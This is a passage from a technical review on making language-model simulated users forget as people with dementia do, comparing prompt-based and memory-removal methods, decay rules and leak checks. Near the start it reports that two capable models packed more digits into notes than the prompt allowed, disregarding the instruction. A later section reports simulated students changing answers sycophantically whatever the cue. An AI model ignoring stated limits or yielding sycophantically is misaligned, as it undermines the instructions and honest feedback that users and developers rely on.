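On digit span, the Compactor cut Llama 3.3 70B from twenty digits to seven, almost exactly the human average, but Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated all twenty and GPT-5.4 repeated nineteen. The software limits the number of notes to four but doesn't limit their length. Only an instruction in the prompt does that, by specifying chunks of one to three items when the test requires an exact sequence. Four notes of three digits hold twelve, so the two most capable models must have put at least five digits in one note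 and did not follow the instruction.

With the Compactor, Llama 3 8B couldn't repeat any digits, yet its humanlikeness on that test rose from 0.324 to 0.677 because zero is closer to people's 6.88 than its earlier score of twenty. A higher humanlikeness score can therefore mean that a simulator is wrong in the other direction. An average close to people's can also mislead. On word recognition, Claude Opus 4.6 with the Compactor averaged 40 words, not far from people's 34, but its humanlikeness was only 0.55, so its results must have been spread very differently from theirs.

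An ordinary summary also discards information, so Wang and colleagues compared the Compactor with one. They had GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B summarize the material in a paragraph and then answer from that paragraph alone. The Compactor matched people more closely on average. Software that carries a summary from one session to the next, as in the toy test by Gupta and Hsu, is therefore likely to leave the simulated user with too much information.

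#### Different mistakes from people's

Even when the models and people failed on the same lists, they usually made different mistakes. With the memory prompt, 87 per cent of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, against 55 per cent of people's. The models often gave the complete list with one or two digits changed in the middle, which looks more like copying the list and adding errors than like forgetting. With the Compactor, the models tended to give the start of the list and stop.

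People often got several digits wrong in a row before getting one right again. After one wrong digit, they got the next one wrong 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for simulators with the memory prompt and 94.1 per cent for simulators with the Compactor.

A simulated woman who forgot the way the Compactor does would either know about her daughter's visit or have nothing to say about it. She would seldom insist on the wrong time, two o'clock, so the test would be of little use for seeing how the companion handles that mistake.

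### Choosing texts for learners

A simulator with a more human memory should also make better predictions about people. To test this, Wang and colleagues generated ten fictional biographies with ten multiple-choice questions each. They wrote four versions of each biography: one in simple language, one in harder language, one with the important facts repeated, and one with irrelevant details added. One hundred people each read one version of one biography for three minutes, then answered from memory. The simulators took the same test. Wang and colleagues then compared pairs of the forty texts to see whether a simulator did better on the same text that people did.

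With ordinary prompts, the most capable models answered everything correctly, so their results didn't distinguish between the texts. Llama 3 8B with the Compactor did best, agreeing with people on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with roughly 47 per cent for the same model with the plain prompt and 50 per cent for a random choice. The improvement was not consistent across models. The human ranking is also shaky, because the hundred readers were spread over forty texts, with only two or three readers for each.

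A companion makes similar choices when it decides whether to tell the woman once that her daughter is coming on Thursday, repeat it, or leave out the news about the weather. If the simulated woman remembers everything, all the choices will appear to work equally well.

### A reading test for schoolchildren

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with a much larger group of people on a single kind of test. In their data, 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 texts. They divided the school classes in half. The 1,198 pupils in one half, who served as the standard for the models, got 0.687 of their answers right on average. The other half averaged 0.661, which gives an idea of how much two groups of real children differ.

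Six models then answered the same questions with instructions to respond as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". Their average scores ranged from 0.956 to 0.985. Balog and Bakken also tried writing the instructions in Norwegian for two models, but this made almost no difference.

The models also did not reproduce the variation between children. Balog and Bakken measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The divergence between two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. For the prompted models, it ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing got only 0.378 of the answers right but came closer, at 0.518, because guessers' scores vary, while nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores.

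Random guessing also matched the children better than the prompted models did on which questions were hard. Its correlation was 0.409, against 0.326 for the best prompted model. The question formats probably explain this. A guess is more likely to be right on a true-or-false question than on one with several boxes to tick, and the children also found the tick-box questions hardest.

More capable models fitted worse. The divergence rose from 0.646 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.732 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.713 for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite to 0.773 for Gemini-3.7-Flash. A developer who waits for a better model to fix excess retention may therefore see it increase.

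#### Reading first, then answering without the text

Balog and Bakken instead propose the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. The model first reads the text and lists at most four facts from it, without answering any questions. The software then deletes the text, and the model answers the questions in a new call, playing a fifth-grader who has only the list. Balog and Bakken call this single-pass reading. They took the number four from the same theory of working memory as Wang and colleagues did, and did not adjust it to fit the pupils' scores.

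They also tried targeted scanning, in which the model sees the question before it chooses its facts. Here it may keep only two.

Single-pass reading brought all six models much closer to the children. The difference in average score fell from 0.269–0.298 to 0.031–0.129, and the divergence fell to 0.086–0.188. GPT-5.4 remained the furthest from the children on both measures.

Targeted scanning left the difference in average score at 0.226 or more, because two facts are usually enough for a model that already has the question. This matters for any simulated user with a memory store, because such stores commonly retrieve items related to the latest message. If the companion asks the woman about Thursday and the software fetches her memories of Thursday, she will remember the visit, even if the software limits her to very few items.

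#### Simpler ways to lower the score

A lower score is easy to produce without limiting memory, so Balog and Bakken tried several simpler methods on two of the models. One was a prompt that described a below-average reader who gets 65 to 70 per cent of answers right. Another randomly changed correct answers from the ordinary prompt to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. They also ran the two-stage method with four facts chosen at random from twelve that the model listed. In the table, "agreement" is the rank correlation between question difficulty for the simulator and for the pupils. The same correlation between two halves of the pupils was 0.845.

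| Method | Llama 3.3 70B: difference in average | Divergence | Agreement | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite: difference in average | Divergence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.179 | 0.285 | 0.713 | 0.220 |
| Prompt for a weak reader | 0.277 | 0.661 | 0.210 | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.320 |
| Random wrong answers | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.065 | 0.001 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Single-pass reading | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.295 |
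| Four facts kept at random | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.266 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| Targeted scanning | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.304 | 0.238 | 0.470 | 0.298 |

The prompt for a weak reader had almost no effect on Llama. It worked well on Gemini, where its results matched the children's on which questions were hard slightly better than those of either form of the two-stage method. An instruction can therefore work, but a developer has to test it on each model and needs to know the right level of performance beforehand. No such figure exists for the chance that a person with dementia remembers yesterday's conversation.

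Random wrong answers produced nearly the same distribution of scores as single-pass reading. Balog and Bakken's stronger evidence for the capacity limit is therefore the agreement on hard questions, which random errors almost eliminate. Even there, 0.3 is far below 0.845.

Keeping four facts at random did about as well as letting the model choose the four. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (Leong, Tomlin and Linzen, 2026) later compared both studies' simulators and found the same result. Balog and Bakken conclude that the number of facts matters more than which facts are kept. But they had already limited the choice, because the model had selected all twelve facts on the list as important.

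No single limit was best on every measure. When Balog and Bakken raised the limit in single-pass reading from two facts to twelve, the scores moved steadily further from the children's, while agreement on hard questions stayed level or improved.

They say the results show only that restricting how much information is available makes the simulator's answers more like pupils' answers, not that it reads or remembers as a child does. The simulator's four facts are accurate paraphrases, whereas a child may miss the point of a text or misremember it. Children also give wrong answers because they are tired or bored, and the simulator can match their average by forgetting even where forgetting didn't cause their mistakes.

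### Why removal works better

To follow an instruction to forget, a model has to work out what the person would have forgotten, keep it out of every reply, and still use what she would have remembered. The text it is supposed to disregard still affects every word it writes. Its training also makes the instruction harder to follow. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers train mainstream models to be capable and to correct themselves, so expert knowledge still shapes their reasoning when a prompt tells them to act like novices. Leaving the fact out of the context removes the need to suppress it.

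Other research suggests that disregarding information is a separate skill from remembering it. In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 dialogues that required them to disregard some information and use the rest. The models did well when they could use all the information, but much worse when they had to disregard some of it. Models with stronger memory weren't correspondingly better at forgetting, which fits Balog and Bakken's finding that more capable models simulated pupils less realistically.

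Prompted simulators also respond to other people with too little regard for what they say. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer because of a particular misunderstanding. A real student should be more likely to change the answer when the teacher addresses that misunderstanding than when the teacher addresses a different one or only says that the answer is wrong. The simulated students changed their answers at nearly the same rate in all three cases. A simulated woman with the visit still in her context might likewise "remember" it after any encouragement from the companion, even if the cue was poor. Her recovery would then not measure the quality of the companion's cues.

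#### An exception: retelling a story

In the study by Wang and colleagues, prompting worked best on narrative free recall. Most models reproduced the story almost word for word with the plain prompt. The memory prompt raised humanlikeness by more than 0.15 for five of the nine models, including GPT-5.4. One version of Qwen3-8B dropped from a perfect recall score of 1.000 to 0.604, which matched the human average.

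The memory prompt did not work on every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.993 with it, so it was still copying. The Compactor brought Claude down to 0.736 and did about as well as the memory prompt or better on nearly all the other models. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which was already close to people with the plain prompt and became slightly less like them with the Compactor.

The success of prompting here may have little to do with memory. For several models, much of the improvement came from the prompt that only told them to simulate a person, without mentioning limited memory. Retelling a story loosely is a familiar way of writing, and it automatically lowers the similarity score. The score doesn't measure whether the model left out the same details a person would.

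The other tests support this reading. With the same memory prompt, GPT-5.4 gave a much vaguer account of a story, yet answered all ten questions about an encyclopaedia passage correctly. Wang and colleagues did not question the models on the story they had just retold, so this comparison is indirect. Still, it suggests that a simulated woman instructed to be forgetful might give a convincingly hazy answer when asked what she and the companion talked about yesterday, but still say three o'clock when asked what time her daughter is coming.

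#### Knowledge in the weights

Removing the visit from the context works because the model has no other source of information about it. Removal doesn't work for public events, word meanings or general knowledge, which are in the weights. A woman with Alzheimer's disease may no longer know who the prime minister is, but the model that plays her can still give the name when it isn't in the context.

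This may also have affected the tests. Wang and colleagues based their factual passages on Wikipedia articles, which are in language models' training data. With the Compactor, Claude Opus 4.6 still answered all ten factual questions, but some of the answers may have come from its weights instead of its four notes. The weights can't fully explain its score, since the model also averaged 9.5 out of 10 on stories written for the test.

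*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests a different way to handle knowledge in the weights. A second model would estimate how likely a person of a given background is to know a fact, and would allow the answer with that probability. The proposal concerns age and education, and the researchers were still exploring it. For dementia, the second model would also need information about what a particular person had forgotten.

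### From a reading test to a companion

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Balog and Bakken studied anyone with dementia or tested memory after a gap of days. Wang's participants were adults with no reported language disorder who answered within minutes of seeing the material. Balog and Bakken's pupils read their texts and answered the questions in one 45-minute sitting. The comparison between telling a model to forget information and removing it concerns what models do with text, so it probably holds for a simulated user with dementia. The human scores and the limit of four do not apply to such a user.

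A capacity limit suits one feature of Alzheimer's disease. If Kopelman was right that patients mainly have trouble acquiring information, it makes sense to restrict what the simulated woman takes in while she is listening. At the end of Monday's session, or several times during it, the software could have the model write a few notes, then replace all but the last few turns of the transcript with those notes.

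Four notes would probably be too many to simulate forgetting. A fifteen-minute chat may contain only one piece of real news, such as "my daughter is coming on Thursday at three", which fits easily into one note. A model that chooses what to keep will keep the visit and drop the remarks about the weather, while someone with dementia might remember the weather instead. To make the simulated user forget the visit, the software would have to allow fewer notes, limit their length, or choose among them at random. Each of those settings needs evidence from people with dementia, which neither study provides.

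The software also has to carry out the deletion. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems for AI assistants by having the user ask them, in conversation, to forget certain facts. No system fully carried out more than 1.5 per cent of the requests. Some left information that simple trick questions could bring out, while others deleted far more than the user wanted. Some systems store the same fact as raw dialogue, as an extracted statement and in a condensed note, so deleting one copy leaves the rest. If the simulated woman's memory runs on such a system, the software has to delete every copy of Thursday's visit that can reach her context, while keeping the companion's and the scorer's copies.

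## Forgetting between sessions

Test software is usually designed to keep a simulated user consistent from one session to the next. With the summaries that In and colleagues supply, for example, a man who chose his honeymoon hotel in March still knows in June which one he chose. To keep him on track within a session, a judge model also checks after every turn which of the planned facts he has mentioned. The next prompt then lists the facts he hasn't mentioned and the ones he has, with an instruction not to repeat those he has.

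This works well for testing an assistant's memory, because scoring requires a record of what the user said and when. But the summary would already give the woman with Alzheimer's disease the time of her daughter's visit, and the instruction would stop her from asking about it twice.

### Four kinds of carry-over

The table shows what the simulated woman would have on Tuesday, after the companion told her on Monday that her daughter is coming on Thursday at three.

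| Carry-over | What she has on Tuesday | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every word of Monday's conversation | She can recall all of it, however long ago it took place |
| Summary | The main points, including the visit | She keeps the facts that a real person would most often ask about again |
| Selective store | Whatever items survived the night | The developer has to choose a survival rule and defend it |
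| Complete reset | The persona and nothing else | She can't learn, stay upset or find the companion familiar |

Merin and colleagues designed their simulated customers to have good recall, and these customers are near the top of the table. The model bases what they say on earlier sessions, so that they can return to an unfinished booking or refer to something they said before.

A complete reset removes too much memory, but it takes little effort and makes a useful comparison, since it shows how the companion handles a user who remembers nothing.

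*Elder-Sim* (2026) describes a platform that simulates older people and stores their memories selectively. Its short-term memory holds up to 100 turns and drops the oldest material first, but tends to keep whatever is clinically important. Separate tiers hold longer-lasting memories, which the software can retrieve in later sessions. The storage rule favours remembering because its purpose is to keep each character stable, but a dementia simulator could use the same parts with a different rule.

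*Elder-Sim* also records the character's feelings as numbers, one for each of seven emotions, including anxiety, sadness and guilt. Because these are stored separately from conversations, software can delete an upsetting conversation and leave the character upset. The experiment by Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues supports keeping the mood for about half an hour after the conversation is forgotten.

### From Monday to Tuesday, step by step

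A selective store can produce forgetting between sessions as follows. The published systems described later each cover only some of these steps.

1. When Monday's session ends, a language model reads the transcript and writes down what the woman took in, with one fact per item. "Your daughter is coming", "the visit is on Thursday" and "the visit is at three" are three items, so she can keep one and lose another.
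2. The software tags each item with the date, a type (such as recent event or childhood memory) and an emotional weight between 0 and 1.
3. It copies the transcript and the items to the test's own record, then removes the transcript from everything the simulated user can read.
4. It moves the clock forward to the next session.
5. It works out each item's chance of survival from the tags and the time that has passed, then draws a random number to decide whether the item survives.
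6. It deletes some of the items that fail the draw and sets others aside as out of reach. A model alters the rest, so that Thursday might become Friday.
7. It starts Tuesday's session in a new call to the model, with a context that contains only the persona and the surviving or altered items.
8. If the companion gives a hint during the session, the software may bring back an item that it had set aside.

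A capacity limit, like the four slots that Wang and colleagues used, belongs in the first step. That step also needs checking, because *From Recall to Forgetting* found that models sometimes add plausible but unspecified details to conversations. In that study, three models checked every conversation, and it was generated again unless all three approved. People also checked a 5 per cent sample for each persona and rejected the whole batch if they found even one inconsistency. If a model writing the woman's items adds that her daughter is bringing the grandchildren, she will "remember" something that nobody told her, and a scorer could blame the companion.

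The random draw in the fifth step has to be done in ordinary code, because language models are unreliable at acting on a stated probability, as Tamvakas found when he tried it. Code can also save the random numbers, so a developer can replay the same night with a second version of the companion.

Altering some items matters because people misremember facts as well as forget them. Leong and colleagues found that memory-limited simulators lose facts where people misremember them, even when the simulators' overall scores are similar to people's.

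#### Bringing items back

The software sets some items aside because a person can fail to recall something that is still in memory. The survey *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024) traces this idea to a 1969 proposal that much forgetting is a failure to retrieve information still held in long-term storage. A simulated user therefore needs some lost items that a hint can restore and others that she never took in, which no hint should bring back.

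The software has to keep the items set aside out of the model's context until it restores them, because otherwise even a poor hint might bring them back. A separate program or model call can compare the companion's hint with these items and, if one matches, draw a random number to decide whether to restore it.

If the software makes a new random draw after every hint, repeated hints quickly raise the chance of restoring an item. With a 0.2 chance per hint, five hints restore the item in 67 per cent of cases, so a companion could look skilful merely because it kept asking. One solution is to draw once per item in each session and apply the result to every similar hint.

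### How quickly items fade

The most common decay rule is exponential, R = exp(−t/S), where R is the chance that an item is still available, t is the time since it was stored, and S is its strength, in the same unit of time. An item with a strength of one day has a 37 per cent chance of still being available after one day, 14 per cent after two days and 0.09 per cent after a week. Doubling the strength raises the one-day chance to 61 per cent.

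Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, applied this rule to a companion called SiliconFriend. Each item began with a strength of 1. Whenever the companion recalled an item, its strength rose by 1 and its age reset to zero. They took the idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured forgetting in the nineteenth century, and they call their version "highly simplified". They tested SiliconFriend with 194 questions about ten days of conversation with 15 virtual users, played by ChatGPT. The rule applied to the companion's memory but not to the virtual users'.

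Gupta and Hsu's rule for their toy uses the same formula with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and a strength of one day, every unused item disappears after 1.2 days. This clears old items from a database, but it would make a simulated user forget everything of the same strength at the same moment. With a random draw, the simulated user can remember the visit and forget the weather on one run, and do the reverse on another.

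When the software draws at random each night to decide whether an item is forgotten, each draw should cover only the time since the previous one. For this rule, that means using exp(−1/S) every night. If the software uses the item's full age each time, items are lost too quickly. An item with a strength of one day would have a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving three nights, because the chances for one, two and three days are multiplied together, whereas the formula gives 5 per cent.

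#### A slower alternative

Under exponential decay, a month-old memory is as likely to disappear tonight as one from this morning, whereas under a power law the older memory is more likely to survive. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how city residents travel, cites research in which the chance of remembering is proportional to t^(−β), where t is elapsed time and a larger β means faster forgetting. Its simulated residents keep each memory until an expiry date, which is later for important memories. Each time the software retrieves a memory, it extends the date by the original lifespan, so a three-day memory retrieved twice lasts nine days.

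The plain power law is infinite at time zero, so a usable version is R = (1 + t)^(−β). The table compares the two rules when both give an item a 30 per cent chance of being remembered after the first night.

| Nights since the item was stored | Exponential (S = 0.83 days) | Power law (β = 1.74) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.7% |
| 15 | Practically zero | 0.8% |

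For a companion that talks with someone daily, the choice between power-law and exponential forgetting makes little difference to any single item, since most items are forgotten within days under either rule. The choice matters more over months. A simulated user who hears 500 facts might still remember four of them after 15 nights under the power law, and none under exponential decay.

It is hard to tell from group data which forgetting rule fits an individual. *Human-inspired Perspectives* cites an argument that averaging many exponential curves can produce what looks like a power law. A developer who wants varied simulated users could therefore give each one exponential decay of a different strength.

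#### Simulated users that forget

The simulated users in RecAgent have a forgetting rule of their own. RecAgent is a system that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*, built to study film recommendations and gossip about films. Its users first place a condensed version of each experience in a short-term memory. When enough similar experiences have reinforced an item, it moves to long-term memory, where the chance of forgetting it is proportional to:

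g = 1 − ((s + r) / 2) × max(r^β, δ)

Here s is the item's importance and r is its recency, both between 0 and 1. (One sentence in the paper swaps these labels, but this reading fits the rest of the paper.) The value β, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply memory falls with age, and δ is a floor that protects old but important memories.

For example, with β = 2 and δ = 0.2, a memory with an importance of 0.8 has g = 0.31 when it is fresh (r = 0.9) and g = 0.91 when it is old (r = 0.1). Without the floor, g for the old memory would be 0.996, so it would almost certainly be forgotten.

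Three people rated how informative and relevant the retrieved memories were in 15 situations. The ratings tested whether the memory supported believable behaviour, but did not test whether the simulated users forgot the same things as real viewers.

RecAgent's rule would give a simulated user with Alzheimer's disease the wrong pattern of memory loss. Its users can always draw on all of their short-term memory when they act, and their newest long-term memories are the least likely to be forgotten. People with Alzheimer's disease often lose recent events first. Any rule that depends only on a memory's age has this fault, since it would erase the woman's years as a teacher before Monday's conversation. The type tag can prevent that by exempting memories of childhood and working life from nightly decay and giving them a separate chance of being available.

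RecAgent also turns anything its users encounter often enough into a lasting memory, which assumes that repetition guarantees remembering. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that makes this assumption easier to remove. The system calculates an item's strength as a weighted sum of the logarithm of how often it has used the item, the item's importance, how often the item has been confirmed, and its emotional salience. It then applies exponential decay and treats the item as forgotten when R reaches 0.05, which takes a time equal to about three times the item's strength.

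For a simulated user with dementia, a developer could reduce the weight on repeated use and keep the others. The weight on emotion should probably be small, because findings conflict on whether people with Alzheimer's disease remember emotional events better.

### The Delft system

For his undergraduate thesis at Delft, submitted in June 2025, Tamvakas built a memory store specifically for simulated dementia. The evaluation was small, and no dementia specialist reviewed the simulated conversations. But the thesis includes the prompts and most of the settings, so other developers can see what he assumed.

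The simulated person is John, an 80-year-old in a care home. He starts with six recent memories and ten distant ones. Each has a stability value, set by hand, and a higher value makes the memory harder to distort. His wife's visit two days ago has a value of 2, the film he watched today has 7, and a nurse's refusal to call his son an hour ago has 10.

Each reply involves up to four steps. First, a model distorts or removes some of John's memories. Another model may then misinterpret what the other person said, to imitate problems with comprehension. A separate prompt generates the reply from the remaining memories. Finally, a model reads the conversation and updates the memory store.

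Tamvakas first wrote the probabilities into the prompts, so that the model would choose between behaviours at those rates. The model didn't follow the rates, and the severity of the symptoms was wrong. He then moved the random choice into code, which picks one behaviour and puts only the instruction for that behaviour into the prompt. This also made the prompts shorter.

One researcher simulated early and late Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia, and gave each persona the Mini-Mental State Examination ten times. He left out tasks that can't be done in text, such as drawing, and rescaled the scores.

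| Persona | Chance of changing a recent memory | Chance of changing a distant memory | Average examination score | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Alzheimer's | 0.6 | 0.1 | 22.95 | 21–26 for mild disease |
| Late Alzheimer's | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8.45 | 0–10 for severe disease |
| Vascular dementia | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21.27 | Average of 20.7 in patients |

When the software changes a memory to simulate early Alzheimer's, it removes the whole memory half the time and part of it 20 per cent of the time. In the other 30 per cent, it swaps the memory for a similar one, mixes it with another or changes a detail. Ignoring stability, a recent memory has a 30 per cent chance of being removed entirely each time the rule runs, and an 18 per cent chance of becoming false. In one transcript, John says he watched "that lion thing", although his original memory was of *Titanic*.

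These chances can't be converted into a rate per night because the thesis gives no unit for how often the rule runs (8 for early Alzheimer's, 4 for the others) and doesn't give the formula that combines stability with the other settings.

#### Corrections that don't last

In early Alzheimer's, John rejects all corrections with a probability of 0.6, accepts them all with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise accepts only those that concern memories marked as changeable. In late Alzheimer's, he accepts them all with a probability of 0.6.

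An accepted correction can disappear if the software distorts the corrected memory at a later turn or the update returns it to an earlier state. If the woman had such a store, the companion could persuade her that her daughter is coming on Thursday, and soon afterwards she could say Friday again. A companion that assumes one correction is enough would then have trouble, as it might with a real user.

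The store marks some gaps, which affects what a simulated user knows. When John completely forgets his wife's name and job, the software replaces the memory with a sentence saying that he doesn't remember her name or what she did. The replacement omits the name and job but still indicates that he had a wife with an occupation and that he has forgotten both details. This works for simulating someone who is aware of a gap, but it wouldn't work for a woman who doesn't know that anyone has told her about a visit.

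#### What the examination scores show

In early Alzheimer's, eight of the ten scores fell within the range for mild disease. John also did worse on questions about recent memory (5 out of 8) than distant memory (6.3 out of 8). The thesis gives his combined memory score as 3.7 out of 16 in one place and 10.7 in another. The 3.7 is probably a copying error, since it equals the score for late Alzheimer's.

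The late-stage scores varied widely. Their average had a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5.23 to 11.67, which goes beyond the range for severe disease, so Tamvakas did not claim a match.

He did claim one for vascular dementia, because a statistical test found no significant difference between the persona's scores and published patient scores. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the scores are similar. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −2.75 to 3.89 points, so the persona's true average could be almost four points above the patients'.

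A match in total score is also weaker evidence because Tamvakas adjusted the probabilities by hand until the symptoms looked as severe as the clinical literature describes. He also reports that late-stage John sometimes kept acting forgetful because he had been forgetful earlier in the conversation, even when the memory was available. Some of John's low scores may therefore come from the model imitating its own previous replies.

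None of these results concerns a second session. To use the store across days, a developer would have to keep it after the session ends and make the distortions depend on the simulated date.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from patients. Suppose the daughter's visit is on Sunday instead of Thursday. The companion tells the woman about it on day 1, then talks with her once a day for the next four days. The item survives each night with a probability of 0.3. She asks about the visit only if the item is gone, and then only once. The companion tells her again, which makes the item as strong as it was on day 1.

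She therefore asks with a probability of 0.7 each day, whatever happened the day before. Over four days, she asks 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 times on average. A simulated user with full memory would ask 0 times, and one with a complete reset would ask 4 times. The chance that she never asks is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081.

| Times she asks in four days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 0.8% | 7.6% | 26.5% | 41.2% | 24.0% |

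In about a quarter of runs, she asks every day, as she would after a complete reset. One run is therefore weak evidence of which kind of carry-over is in use, or of how a companion handles it. With 50 runs, the average number of questions would have a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to easily distinguish 2.8 from 4.

The result depends heavily on how retelling affects the woman's memory. If she never stores the companion's later answers, the average rises to 3.6. If each day's mention of the visit also strengthens the item, as in MemoryBank, the average falls to about 1.6. A developer who copies that rule assumes that hearing an answer repeatedly makes a person remember it, which the trials of spaced retrieval don't support.

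Making a simulated user forget more can make her ask fewer questions, because she has to remember enough to have a reason to ask. The example assumes that the woman keeps some sense that her daughter might be coming, perhaps because her persona says she often wonders about it. Suppose instead that "your daughter is coming" is a separate item, which also has a 0.3 probability of surviving each night, and that the companion never raises the subject. She can then ask about the day only while she remembers the visit, and once she forgets it, nobody reminds her. Her average falls to 0.3 questions in four days.

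#### Choosing the probability

The example needs a figure for how likely a person with dementia is to remember a conversation the next day. Searches of arXiv and PubMed up to October 2026 found no study that compares forgetting across sessions in a simulated user with forgetting in real people with dementia.

Existing dementia simulators have been tested in other ways. In *MEMOR-E* (2026), personas at three stages of Alzheimer's disease answered ten questions on memory, knowledge and reasoning, and a second model correctly identified the stage of four out of six personas. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), 14 people with experience of dementia care rated 112 turns and found the behaviour moderately to highly plausible. These ratings do not test forgetting between sessions, because a turn can seem plausible even if it relies on a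 conversation the person would have forgotten.

*DemMA* (2026) calls consistency over time a core challenge in simulating people with dementia and builds each patient from separate layers for background, personality and memory. These layers could help a simulated patient remain the same person from week to week, but they don't specify how quickly the patient should forget.

Running the test at several rates shows how much the rate affects the results. In the example, nightly survival of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives averages of 3.6, 2.8 and 1.6 questions. If one version of the companion does better at all three, the developer can choose it without knowing the right rate. If the ranking changes, the developer can't yet use the test to choose between them.

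### Leaks and how to find them

A survival rule has no effect if information about the visit reaches the simulated woman by another route. Four routes are likely, and each needs its own check.

| Leak | How the visit gets through | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persona text | The persona mentions the daughter's visits, or tells the model to draw on a list of memories | Run the persona with an empty store and ask about the week ahead |
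| Summaries | A summary written before the item was lost still mentions the visit, or something that implies it | Ask indirect questions, such as whether she needs to buy flour |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's private notes from an earlier step mention the visit | Search the full text of every call, including the reasoning, for a planted detail |
| Shared logs | The simulated user's software reads the companion's memory store | Put a made-up fact in the companion's store only, then ask the simulated user about it |

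The persona is the easiest to overlook, because developers write it to make a character vivid. In their prompt, Ma and colleagues tell the model to read the person's memory bank carefully before writing anything, and they include a section on bringing up memories unprompted. Both instructions suit their healthy users. In a dementia test, the persona should contain only what the woman would know on every day of the simulation. Everything else should go in the store, where the software can remove it.

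Summaries leak a forgotten fact because they repeat it. MemoryBank, for example, stores daily summaries, an overall summary and a portrait of the user's personality alongside the original dialogue. The software should write new summaries from only the remaining items. Even then, those items may reveal the fact. Xie and colleagues include requests to forget unstated conclusions that follow from other facts. "You want to bake on Thursday morning" and "your daughter loves your apple cake" might be enough for a model to work out who is coming.

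Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and test software may hide that reasoning from the companion but keep it in the simulated user's context. If the call that changes Thursday to Friday shares that context, its reasoning will leave both days there. This risk is inferred from how such software works, and no study that measures it turned up. It is safest to alter memories in a separate call and pass only the result to the simulated user. If a provider hides the reasoning, a developer can run the same session with and without the earlier reasoning and compare the replies.

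Shared logs can include more than a common database. In and colleagues warn that one user's information can reach another through shared indexes, caches and retrieval software. These could also connect a companion to the simulated user testing it.

#### Asking without disturbing the test

Asking the woman directly about the visit would remind her of it and spoil the rest of the run. The developer can instead ask a copy of her, so that the original continues without having heard the question. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes this method for simulated patients. At four points in each conversation, the researchers started a fresh copy of the patient with the history so far, asked it a reworded version of a question that the original had answered, and compared the two answers. They were checking consistency, but the same method can show what a simulated user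 still knows.

A correct answer from the copy may be a guess. There are only seven days in a week, and families often visit at weekends, so a model could say Sunday without any leak. A developer can measure the guessing rate in a version of the simulation with no mention of the visit. An odd detail, such as a train that arrives at 3.17, is harder to guess.

The probe needs a second control in which the woman keeps the item, because a question that doesn't elicit the item even then can't detect a leak. Xie and colleagues use this kind of control for AI assistants. They ask the same question after two conversations that are identical except that in one the user asks the assistant to forget something, and they give the system no credit for forgetting what it never stored.

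They also try five indirect approaches, including role play, true-or-false guesses and questions that require several steps of reasoning. And they ask about three facts that should have survived, to catch systems that delete too much. This check is useful for simulated users too, because John sometimes acted as if he had forgotten things that were still in his store.

If the companion tells the woman on Tuesday that her daughter is coming, the reminder is a cue, not a leak, and she should be able to use it. A real companion would remind her too. To tell cues from leaks, the software can record who first mentions the visit in each session. If the woman mentions it first on a day when the visit is neither in her store nor restored by a cue, the developer should check for a leak before blaming or crediting the companion.

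## Repeating, asking again and remembering wrongly

After the software deletes the daughter's visit, the simulated woman can no longer mention it, but the model still has to write her reply when the companion brings up Thursday. People with dementia respond to a missing memory in several ways, and a companion has to handle each one differently. Deleting the item doesn't determine which response the model will produce.

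### Four responses to a missing memory

Suppose the companion told the woman about the visit on Monday and she has forgotten it by Tuesday.

She may admit that she has forgotten, in which case the companion only has to tell her again. For example, the companion asks whether she is looking forward to Thursday, and she answers, "Thursday? You've probably told me, but it's gone."

She may repeat a question as if asking it for the first time. In the middle of a chat about the garden, she says, "Is anybody coming to see me this week?" The companion tells her her daughter is coming on Thursday at three. She replies, "How lovely. Nobody told me."

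She may retell a story as new. On Monday, the news of the visit reminded her of the time her daughter dropped an apple cake on the vicar's shoes. On Tuesday, the companion mentions the visit again. "I don't think I've told you about the cake and the vicar," she says, and tells the whole story again.

She may also recall something false. The companion asks about her plans for Thursday, and she says, "A quiet day, I think. My daughter came yesterday." When the companion says the visit hasn't happened yet, she insists that she and her daughter had tea together.

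| Response | What she has lost | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the gap | The news of the visit | Awareness that her memory is poor |
| Asking as if for the first time | The news, and any memory of having asked | A reason to wonder about visitors |
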